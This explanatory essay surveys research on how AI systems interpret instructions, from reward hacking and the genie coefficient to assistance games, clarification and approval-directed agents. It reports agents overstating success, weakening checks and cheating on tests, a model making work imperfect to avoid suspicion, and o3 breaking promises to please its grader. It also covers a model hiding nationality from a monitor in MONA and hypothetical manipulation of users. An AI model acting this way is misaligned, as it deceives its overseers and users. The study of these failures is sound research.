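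The problem also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites the research organisation Transluce, which analysed real coding sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. In 2026, AI agents taking tests also broke into the computer systems of outside organisations.

Newer models don't always cheat more. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In another benchmark in Rogero's survey, more capable models did less reward hacking overall.

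A low rate of misbehaviour can also have more than one explanation. METR found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was easy to see, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it might only have learned to avoid detection.

### The genie coefficient

Most of these experiments measure cheating on tests, often in programming, but an assistant that books flights or handles refunds can go wrong in many other ways. In July 2026, Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* proposed measuring the gap between what users ask an AI agent to do and what it does.

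They distinguish two kinds of genie. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, takes a request literally and delivers the wrong thing. For example, it might deal with spam calls by changing the user's phone number. A "golem" genie delivers the right thing but does damage along the way. It might get its user a concert ticket by posing as millions of buyers in the online queue. A Dionysus genie's stated outcome matches the wish poorly, but a golem's may match it well while leaving out the effects on other people.

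An ordinary mistake, such as sending figures for the wrong quarter, wouldn't count as genie behaviour. The standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, so people have to judge the results. Schneier and Raghavan recommend separate benchmarks for fields such as coding, law and medicine. Testers would give the agent real tools in an isolated copy of a real system, and include tempting shortcuts and some tasks with no honest solution. They could also give the same request in several contexts that call for different responses.

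The score would depend on the agent's worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Testers would run the same model with different amounts of freedom, since the software around a model determines which tools it can use and when it has to check with its user. They would also have to measure whether the agent finishes its work. Otherwise an agent could earn a perfect score by refusing every request or asking endless questions.

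Nobody seems to have applied the genie coefficient yet. The essay gives no formula for it, and neither the essay nor its September follow-up reports a score for any model. ImpossibleBench already meets part of the description, because its tasks have no honest solution, but it covers only programming and counts every cheat equally. The harm weights would probably be the hardest part to build, because someone has to decide how much worse it is to hack an airline than to annoy a user with a wrong booking.

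In the follow-up, *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan argue that AI has not yet learned to grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. This could explain the failures, but much of the experimental evidence fits it poorly.

### Misunderstanding, inattention or pursuit of the score

Some failures are probably misunderstandings. The loosest instruction in ImpossibleBench asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. It was impossible to do both, so a model might reasonably have thought that the tests took priority. Rogero's survey also cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

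But misunderstanding doesn't explain why a model would recognise afterwards that the user didn't want what it had done, or why o1-preview itself distinguished winning from winning fairly. It is also a poor explanation for why the Mythos model made its solution imperfect on purpose, since the model had no reason to avoid suspicion if it thought it had done what people wanted.

A chatbot that rhymes after a request for unrhymed verse may understand the requirement but lose track of it. If such inattention were the main cause of these failures, more time to reason should help. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite. All the models they compared gamed their tasks more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning, so inattention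 may still account for some of their failures.

The remaining explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue the score. This is hard to test because a model pursuing the score behaves the same as one trying to help whenever helping earns a high score. Højmark and colleagues distinguished these cases by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work.

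Two copies of the same model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete its coding task.

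The researchers tested versions of o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning, neither of which had safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the reverse pattern. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The two versions differed similarly in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

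The researchers' first experiments on o3 count against the explanation that later versions are simply better at absorbing documents. These experiments set different authorities against one another on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, the grader's preference influenced the model more as training went on, while results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right one, but it often failed for the model trained to please users.

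The growth was clear in some coding evaluations and uncertain in others, and the versions of o3 in the study were not the product that OpenAI released. The study is still the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model prioritise its score over its developers' intent. Its findings are also consistent with the results from the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared.

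A model like this tries to satisfy the grader rather than follow instructions literally. In one example that Højmark and colleagues picked out, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The late version of o3 ignored the request in order to satisfy the grader, so it followed neither the letter nor the intent of the instruction. If the grader had rewarded odd numbers, the same model would have appeared to follow the instruction.

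## Can the system infer preferences from the words?

The methods described so far put the instruction into the objective, either as a condition to meet or as a text for a judge to apply. In another proposal, the objective is instead to do what the speaker would prefer. The system doesn't know what that is, so it treats the instruction as evidence. "Get her out safely" changes what the system believes the speaker would prefer, and it acts on those beliefs.

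Write θ for a hypothesis about the speaker's preferences, and U(a; θ) for how good action a would be if θ were true. The rule is:

choose the action a for which the sum of P(θ | words) × U(a; θ) over all θ is highest.

The system uses Bayes' rule to calculate P(θ | words), the probability that the speaker has preferences θ given the words they used. For each θ, it multiplies the prior probability by the probability that someone with those preferences would have used those words, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

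### What one word can do

Suppose a man asks a system to get his mother out of a burning building safely, and the system considers two hypotheses about him. The numbers are invented.

| | He cares only that she survives | He also cares about injury |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance that he would add "safely" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prior × chance | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Probability after hearing "safely" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
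| Value of a rough rescue | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Value of a careful rescue | 0.90 | 0.88 |

A rough rescue is a little faster, so it is slightly better if he cares only about survival, but it is much worse if he minds a broken hip. Its expected value is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.455. The careful rescue has an expected value of about 0.88, so the system chooses it.

If he had left out "safely", the probability that he cares about injury would have fallen to 0.37. The careful rescue would still have scored higher, 0.89 to 0.75, as it does whenever the probability that he cares is above about 0.09. Unlike a probability maximiser, this system ignores injury only if it has good evidence that the speaker doesn't mind.

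### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a two-player game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what happens and on θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it.

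The original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone's behaviour and works out which reward would explain it. That method alone could give a robot the wrong goal. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, without adopting the goal of getting coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its estimate of θ changes.

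Sharing a reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. In the paper's example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so if she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples. The robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that expects her to teach will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

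In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). A robot that assumes she is only trying to make the best two items would misread her. A system can misread words in the same way, because people often choose them to prevent a misunderstanding.

The researchers tested this in a simulation where a human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then acted alone. An "expert" human went straight to the best square and stayed there, while a teaching human also visited the other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after the teaching. It did best when it assumed the human was fairly sensible but not perfect. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random, and if it assumes the human is perfect, many different preferences may predict exactly the same path.

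No real people took part, and the calculations are slow even for small problems. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially and removed the assumption that the human is rational. An assistance game describes what a system should do if its objective already refers to the speaker's preferences. Neither paper covers how to give a trained language model that objective.

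### How likely was the speaker to say that?

The rescue example relies on the guess that a man who cares about injury is four times as likely to say "safely" as one who doesn't. A theory of how speakers choose words could replace the guess. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed one, later known as the rational speech acts model, that expresses Grice's idea of a cooperative speaker mathematically.

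In their model, a speaker who wants to pick out an object prefers words that apply to few other objects. If |w| is the number of objects in view to which word w applies, then

P(w | object) = (1/|w|) ÷ (the sum of 1/|w′| over all words w′ that apply to the object).

The listener uses this probability in Bayes' rule, together with how likely each object was to come up anyway.

Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". Taken literally, the word fits the first two equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. The formula gives that speaker a probability of 1/3 of saying "blue", compared with 1/2 for a speaker who meant the blue square. If the speaker was equally likely beforehand to mean either object, the listener should be 60% sure that the speaker means the blue square.

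Frank and Goodman asked 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use, and 263 others to bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group bet on the object after hearing an unknown word, which measured how noticeable each object was. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets and 0.99 with the second's. Some predictions were easy because a word such as "green" can rule out an object. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation for listeners was still 0.87.

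Coloured shapes are a much simpler case than "safely", because everyone agrees on which objects are blue. The linguist Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman extended the model to adjectives whose standard depends on context. *Fixing free parameters*, a textbook chapter, explains that semanticists had left open how context sets the standard for a word such as "expensive". In the extended model, the listener infers the standard and the facts together. Linglib, an online library of linguistic models, gives the formula, which for "safe" would be:

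P(s, t | "safe") ∝ P("safe" | s, t) × P(s) × P(t),

where s is the actual level of risk and t is the highest risk that counts as safe. If t were so high that almost everything counted as safe, the word would carry almost no information and a speaker would have little reason to use it. If t were extremely low, the speaker could hardly ever use the word truthfully. The most probable standards are therefore somewhere in between, and they depend on which risks are normal for the kind of thing under discussion.

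The system then has a range of possible standards, each with a probability, which also helps with borderline cases. In the earlier example of a patient transfer, a maximiser preferred a plan with a 99% chance of success and a risk just under the limit to a far safer plan with a 98% chance. Suppose a system instead thinks there is a 60% chance that the first plan is safe enough for the doctor, and a 99.9% chance that the second is. The probability of a successful transfer that is also safe enough is then about 0.59 for the first plan and 0.98 for the second, so the system chooses the second, as a sensible nurse would.

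### Listening and watching

People also expect their actions to show what they mean. Someone who walks towards a door with full hands and says "Can you hold that?" rarely has to say which door. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that uses both people's words and their actions as evidence of what they mean.

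CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal and a plan for what each of them should do to reach it, and mentions only some important steps. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a plan and compares it with the person's actions so far. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be as a summary of that plan. CLIPS combines these results into a probability for each goal and takes the action with the lowest expected cost to the person.

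The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a game where a player has to reach one of four gems, often behind locked doors. The player makes some moves and then gives a single instruction. In one problem, the player asks for a red key when there are three. In another, the player asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS picks up both. The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions, a program that followed the instruction literally, and OpenAI's GPT-4V. They also asked 100 people to judge 15 problems each.

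| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Length of plan compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal (efficient version) | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

CLIPS's judgements also correlated closely with people's average judgements, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for how to help. In a second set of 25 problems, about household tasks, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the words alone. In one problem, a person lays three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that they want three of each.

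GPT-4V is an old model, so we can't infer from its score how well current models would do. Comparing CLIPS with reduced versions of itself is more informative, because it isolates what the extra evidence adds. But CLIPS checks every possible goal, which is easy with four gems but impossible with everything a person might want from a rescue.

Any assistant of this kind that has stood still so far might take its own inactivity as evidence that the person's goal requires no help. CLIPS avoids this mistake by learning from the person's actions and not its own.

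### What the speaker never thought about

Both CLIPS and the rational speech acts model explain why a speaker chose certain words. A speaker may also leave something out because she never thought of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this case with a designer who writes a reward function instead of an English instruction.

The designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only dirt paths and grass in mind, so in one version she awards 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot then has to work in a place that also has lava. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight over the lava.

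The researchers' robot treats the reward function as evidence instead. It assumes that Alice was likely to choose a function that leads to good results in the place she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that place),

where β measures how good a designer she is. In a place without lava, functions that punish lava, ignore it or reward it all lead to the same behaviour. Alice's choice is therefore no evidence about lava either way, and the robot remains uncertain about it.

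Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth +1 and −1, the average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward ignores it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of possible reward functions and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. A prior that assigns high probability to most unplanned damage being unwelcome would have a similar effect.

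In simple maps, this robot reliably avoided the lava. It also avoided the lava when its sensors supplied only 50 raw measurements and nobody had defined a category for lava. It did less well when Alice's reward function relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to explain behaviour based on those labels with a simple function of the raw measurements, which made it harder for the robot to judge how uncertain to be.

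The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expected that the robot would use its uncertainty better by asking the designer about such things.

### When is a question worth asking?

In the rescue example, the system is 90% sure that the man cares about injury. If it asked and he answered truthfully, it would choose the careful rescue when he cares about injury and the rough one when he doesn't. The expected value would be 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 0.887. If it doesn't ask, the careful rescue is worth about 0.882, so asking gains only about 0.005. If waiting for the answer lowers the value of either rescue by 0.01, the system should act without asking.

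The gain from asking is small because the answer matters only in the 10% of cases where he would prefer the rough rescue, and even then it improves the result by just 0.05. Suppose instead that he asks for his mother's medicine, which is equally likely to be in either of two bags. Bringing the right bag is worth 1 and bringing the wrong one is worth nothing, so asking raises the expected value from 0.5 to 1. The value of a question is the chance that the answer will change the action, multiplied by how much better the new action would be.

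*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) described KnowNo, an early system for language-model robots. It used a simpler rule, asking for help when more than one option looked plausible. For example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each of the five.

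These confidence scores may be badly wrong, so the researchers collected 400 example situations and labelled the correct action in each. They then set a cut-off low enough for the correct action to clear it in a chosen share of cases, such as 85%. In a new situation, the robot acts if only one option clears the cut-off and asks a person if several do. This guarantees roughly the chosen success rate even with a poor language model, because the robot then asks for help more often.

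In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a person whose preferences it only partly knew. With a target of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help at 58% of the steps. It completed only 38% without help. Another method with a similar success rate asked for help at 72% of the steps.

The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples, people answer truthfully, and the robot can carry out its plan. KnowNo's rule also weights every failure equally, so putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl counts as much as setting fire to a microwave.

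### Do language-model agents ask well?

By 2026, many researchers were studying this problem in AI agents that use software tools. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) comes closest to the calculation above. It treats each of the user's answers as evidence about their goal, and has the agent ask a question only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty and improve what it does next.

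Current models don't do this reliably by themselves. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained models with two rewards. The first depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which teaches it what to ask.

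Models also make different mistakes when asking for clarification. In *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with information removed, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials where it asked anything. Gemini models more often asked too little, in 31% of such trials. Across all models, too little clarification occurred in 26% of trials overall and 48% of those where the task failed. Asking too little may have caused some of these failures, but harder tasks could have led to both.

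Training can improve this. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of cases, including instructions that were already clear. The second figure is more useful, since an agent could score perfectly on the first by always asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a model for programming tasks that matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, by asking about things that affected the task and that users were likely to know. Both *LHAW* and *Asking What Matters* used simulated users, and real ones may be less patient.

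An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts this separately from asking a question and from failing to notice that anything is missing. Stating an assumption takes almost none of the user's time and works well if they can still correct the result, but it would be little use if they can't, as when the user's mother has already gone out of the window.

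*AM-Bench* (2026) reports the most worrying result for a word like "safely". It estimates that getting answers to their questions would do little to stop agents from violating constraints, although it would raise their completion rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by 8 when background information was missing or ambiguous. An agent that doesn't know what to produce usually has an obvious question to ask, but it may have no reason to ask about a limit it doesn't know exists.

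### When the true preference isn't on the list

Bayes' rule can't give weight to a hypothesis that isn't on the system's list. The two hypotheses about the man in the rescue example cover survival and injury, but neither covers the family who would lose their fire crew. The family's loss therefore still gets zero weight, as it did when the system maximised only the probability of the stated outcome. Suppose taking that crew would add 0.02 to the value of the careful rescue under both hypotheses, raising its expected value from about 0.88 to about 0.90. The system would take the crew, and no amount of evidence about survival and injury would change that choice.

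Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method can't work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For instance, if their robot had only the colour values of each square, its simple reward functions probably couldn't express what Alice wanted.

One reply is that the list can include hypotheses no designer would have thought to write into an objective. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible true rewards can differ from those the designer could choose from. A language model could also suggest many more concerns than a programmer would, including the other family.

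A small probability is often enough to change the system's choice. If the system assigns a 5% chance that the man would rate a rescue with the diverted crew at only 0.2, the expected value of that plan falls from about 0.90 to about 0.87. The system then chooses the careful rescue without that crew, which has an expected value of about 0.88. The designer doesn't have to know the man's view of the other family, as long as the system accounts for the possibility that he has one.

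### Preferences or mistakes?

A harder objection applies even if the list includes every possible preference. What people say and do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

They write R for a person's reward function and p for the "planner" that turns it into behaviour, including all of the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Very different pairs can produce exactly the same behaviour:

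- the person wants roughly what we would expect and makes ordinary human mistakes;
- the person wants the exact opposite and reliably fails to get it;
- the person wants nothing and acts out of habit;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment and never makes a mistake.

More observation doesn't help, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the last two are among the simplest that fit, and the second is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses two signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is much more complicated, because it has to describe every human bias in detail. For example, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

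In the rescue example, the sensible interpretation depends on the chances of 0.8 and 0.2. If people tended to say the opposite of what they wanted, the two numbers would be swapped, and hearing "safely" would lower the probability that the man cares about injury from 0.7 to 0.37. The system can't tell from his words alone which order is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a few into the system. They also give arguments for their claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated, but they don't prove it.

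Builders can assume that people who ask a system to act "safely" usually want safety. Such assumptions are harder to make when people's words and actions conflict. Suppose a patient asks her doctor to keep her as healthy as possible but smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She may value smoking more than a longer life, or she may have an addiction she would gladly lose. Doctors disagree about such patients too, so a shared assumption may not settle the case.

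### When the system stops listening

As the system becomes more certain, it gains less from asking. In the rescue example, the expected gain from asking is 0.05 times the probability that the man cares only about survival. At 10% this is 0.005, but at 0.1% it is 0.00005, so almost any delay does more harm than the answer is worth. The same calculation applies to waiting for his permission or letting him stop the rescue. In the learning game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied in 2016, the robot eventually acts without supervision and relies on its average estimate of the human's preferences.

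If the system's hypotheses include the man's real preferences and its model of his behaviour is sound, stopping does little harm, because by the time it stops asking it can predict his answers. The danger comes from a system that has become certain of something false. Suppose it has only the two original hypotheses and takes the crew from the other family, and the man shouts, "Leave them where they are!" If the shout is equally improbable under both hypotheses, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the system carries on as if he were panicking. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise warn that a faulty model of people's rewards can lead a system to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

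Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". A system can do this only if the right purpose is among its hypotheses, but builders can make it less likely to converge on a wrong one. They can have the system treat a correction that none of its hypotheses predicted as a sign that a hypothesis is missing. They can also keep it from becoming too certain by having it assume that preferences can change, whereas the original game keeps the human's preferences, θ, fixed.

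A more direct remedy is to make the system stop whenever the person tells it to, however little it expects to learn. This loses some value when the person really is panicking, but it lets the man save the other family even if the system has never considered that he might care about them.

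## What should fill the gaps: approval, considered wishes or written principles?

Before a system can infer what someone wants, its builders have to decide what counts as wanting something. Suppose a patient who smokes 20 cigarettes a day tells a medical system, "Make me as healthy as possible." She enjoys smoking but doesn't mention it. The system would choose a different plan depending on whether it followed her words, her habits or her long-term good.

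### Six readings of one request

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. The right-hand column applies each to the smoker.

| What the system follows | What it would probably do for her |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what she told it to do | Keep her from tobacco by whatever means work best, perhaps in a sterile room |
| Expressed intentions: what she meant | Look after her health without taking over her life, and ask about the smoking |
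| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour shows | Keep her supplied with cigarettes |
| Informed preferences: what she would want if she were rational and informed | Help her quit, but only if she would want to once she understood the risks |
| Interests: what is objectively good for her | Discourage smoking, but protect her independence and friendships too |
| Values: what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Let her smoke where it harms nobody else, on one common view |

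Gabriel reports that researchers broadly agree nobody wants the first row taken to extremes. Expressed intentions are a better guide, because a system that interprets them correctly would not lock her up. But she may intend something harmful or misinformed, and a very fast system may have to act before she has formed any intention.

Behaviour is easier to observe than intention, and economists have long studied revealed preferences. Gabriel's main objection is that people often choose things that harm them, because of addiction or because they care far more about this evening than about life at seventy. People also have preferences about how others live, and some of those are malicious. People adapt to misfortune too, so a woman ill for years may ask for little because she no longer hopes for more. Her daily choices also reveal little about what she would want in an emergency she has never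 faced.

Relying on her informed preferences corrects for her factual mistakes, but she may know every risk and still want to smoke. As David Hume argued, a person can reason well and know the facts while having any goal, including a self-destructive one. Some philosophers reply that certain goals, such as devoting a life to counting blades of grass, are irrational in themselves, but they disagree about which goals those are.

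People agree more about interests. Most lists of what makes a life go well include health, shelter, relationships and autonomy. Autonomy conflicts with health in the smoker's case, so the list doesn't settle whether to take her cigarettes away. The system also isn't entitled to do something just because it is good for her, since an organ taken from an unwilling stranger might be very good for her.

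Gabriel therefore favours the last row, in the form of moral principles that leave room for the person's own choices. John Stuart Mill's harm principle is an example, since it would let her smoke but not beside another patient's bed. Watching what people do can't settle which principles to use or who may choose them, because people can be wrong. Gabriel thinks the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles that people with different beliefs can accept, and that this doesn't require finding the true moral theory first.

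### Asking her before and after

The most direct way to fill the gaps is to have the system describe its plan and the likely consequences, then let the patient approve or reject it. She would reject the sterile room at once, although she would never have thought to forbid it in advance.

This works if she understands the description and the system didn't choose it to win her over. A system trying to win her over will describe the plan as "a quiet room with round-the-clock care" rather than "you'll never go outside again". Arbital lists this as an unsolved problem: how a machine can explain things to people without optimising its explanations for how good they seem.

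In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the user of the Outcome Pump judges the result afterwards and can press the Emergency Regret Button, which almost always resets time. Suppose the user can reach the button after 99 of every 100 explosions and presses it each time, and a press resets time with probability 0.9999. Out of 100 explosions, one gets through because nobody could press the button, and about 0.01 get through despite a press. The button makes explosions about 99 times rarer relative to rescues that nobody regrets, but in 99% of the explosions that still happen, the user is dead, trapped or unconscious.

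A maximiser would exploit this gap much more. Suppose the medical system maximises the probability that the patient reports no regrets after a year. Honest help with quitting produces that report 70% of the time, since some people miss smoking and blame the clinic. Falsified test results produce it 90% of the time, and a drug that leaves her permanently placid produces it 97% of the time, so the system chooses the drug. The system can change her future opinion, and doing so is often easier than giving her care that merits her approval.

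### Rating actions instead of results

Paul Christiano proposed a different use of approval in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a human, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh may think about consequences when he rates an action, but Arthur doesn't search for actions that will leave Hugh pleased later.

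The two rules can disagree even when they use the same ratings. Suppose the system could hypnotise the smoker and so raise every rating she gives by 0.2.

| | Her rating of honest advice | Her rating of hypnosis |
|---|---|---|
| In her normal state | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Under hypnosis | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A system that maximises the rating it receives hypnotises her, because she would rate hypnosis 0.8 once it had worked, but would rate honest advice 0.7 in her normal state. Arthur compares the two actions within the same row, and gives honest advice because it scores 0.1 higher in both rows.

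This protection can fail if hypnosis reverses her ranking. Suppose she rates honest advice 0.7 and hypnosis 0.2 in her normal state, but 0.3 and 0.9 under hypnosis. If Arthur assigns probability p to her being under hypnosis when she gives her ratings, it expects a rating of 0.7 − 0.4p for honest advice and 0.2 + 0.7p for hypnosis. Hypnosis wins when p is above about 0.45, so if Arthur expects to hypnotise her, it has a reason to do it. Christiano suggested asking how she would rate an action if Arthur didn't take it, so that the rating reflects her normal state.

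In *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steve Byrnes defends this part of the idea but rejects IDA, the training method Christiano hoped to use for it. If the present, unmanipulated person judges every plan, then "brainwash the person" gets a low score. Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. A man who admires an honest friend wants the friend's approval, but he won't trick the friend into thinking he is honest to get it, because he imagines the friend being appalled by the plan.

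Byrnes names two problems that he can't solve. The first is that no human can inspect the billions of plans that a capable machine would consider, so the machine needs a learned substitute for human judgement, and strong optimisation can exploit the substitute's mistakes. The second is that even an accurate substitute is limited by the knowledge of the person it copies. If the machine is inventing a new technology, that person can't tell whether its next idea is any good, and the substitute's verdict would be no more reliable.

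Christiano accepted a limit of this kind. An approval-directed machine playing chess for Hugh makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, so it plays only as well as the weaker of the two. More time to think and better assistants would raise Hugh's level. In return, Christiano expected mistakes to be mild. If Hugh rates actions carelessly because he is tired, the machine acts carelessly but doesn't start working against him.

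Even a careful judge's ratings have to reflect how much worse one mistake is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. For the ratings to capture what "safely" was meant to add, Hugh has to rate a fatal crossing far below an unnecessary half-hour detour.

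### Would people approve a fatal plan by mistake?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much protection approval gives. Christiano argued that people predictably won't order their own deaths, and Arbital's *Act based agents* extends this point to approval. Yudkowsky expected a powerful search to find a proposal that people would approve by mistake and that would kill them. Both can be right, because people's reactions to ordinary plans may be predictable even if they would mistakenly approve a deadly plan selected from an enormous number to win their approval.

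In Arbital's record of the discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky also considered a machine that usually predicts its user's answer and only occasionally asks. Christiano argued that if a machine that always asks is safe, this one will be safe too unless it makes a bad prediction. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a user who raises a vital objection about once in 100 rounds. The best single guess for every round is "no objection", so a machine that always acts on its best guess would miss the objection. A series of individually reasonable predictions could therefore be disastrous.

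### What happens when results leak into approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the difference between judging steps in advance and rewarding what they lead to. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. If r is the reward at each step, it trains the model to maximise

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA, the Google DeepMind method that gives the paper its name, trains the first step to maximise only

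r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what actually happens. The model can still take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model stopped triggering the monitor but still conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary. Given identical finances, it described an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one, then rejected her because of that description. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decision.

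The researchers then changed where the approval came from. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and approved the summary if the decision turned out well. The hidden signals came back. The model being trained had no future reward of its own, but it could still gain approval by influencing the copy. For the smoker, this suggests that a system should be rewarded if she finds its plan sensible when she hears it, and not for how content she is afterwards.

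MONA doesn't prevent tricks that pay off in a single step. A system could still flatter its overseer into approving a bad plan, because the approval comes immediately. MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think better monitoring is enough for those.

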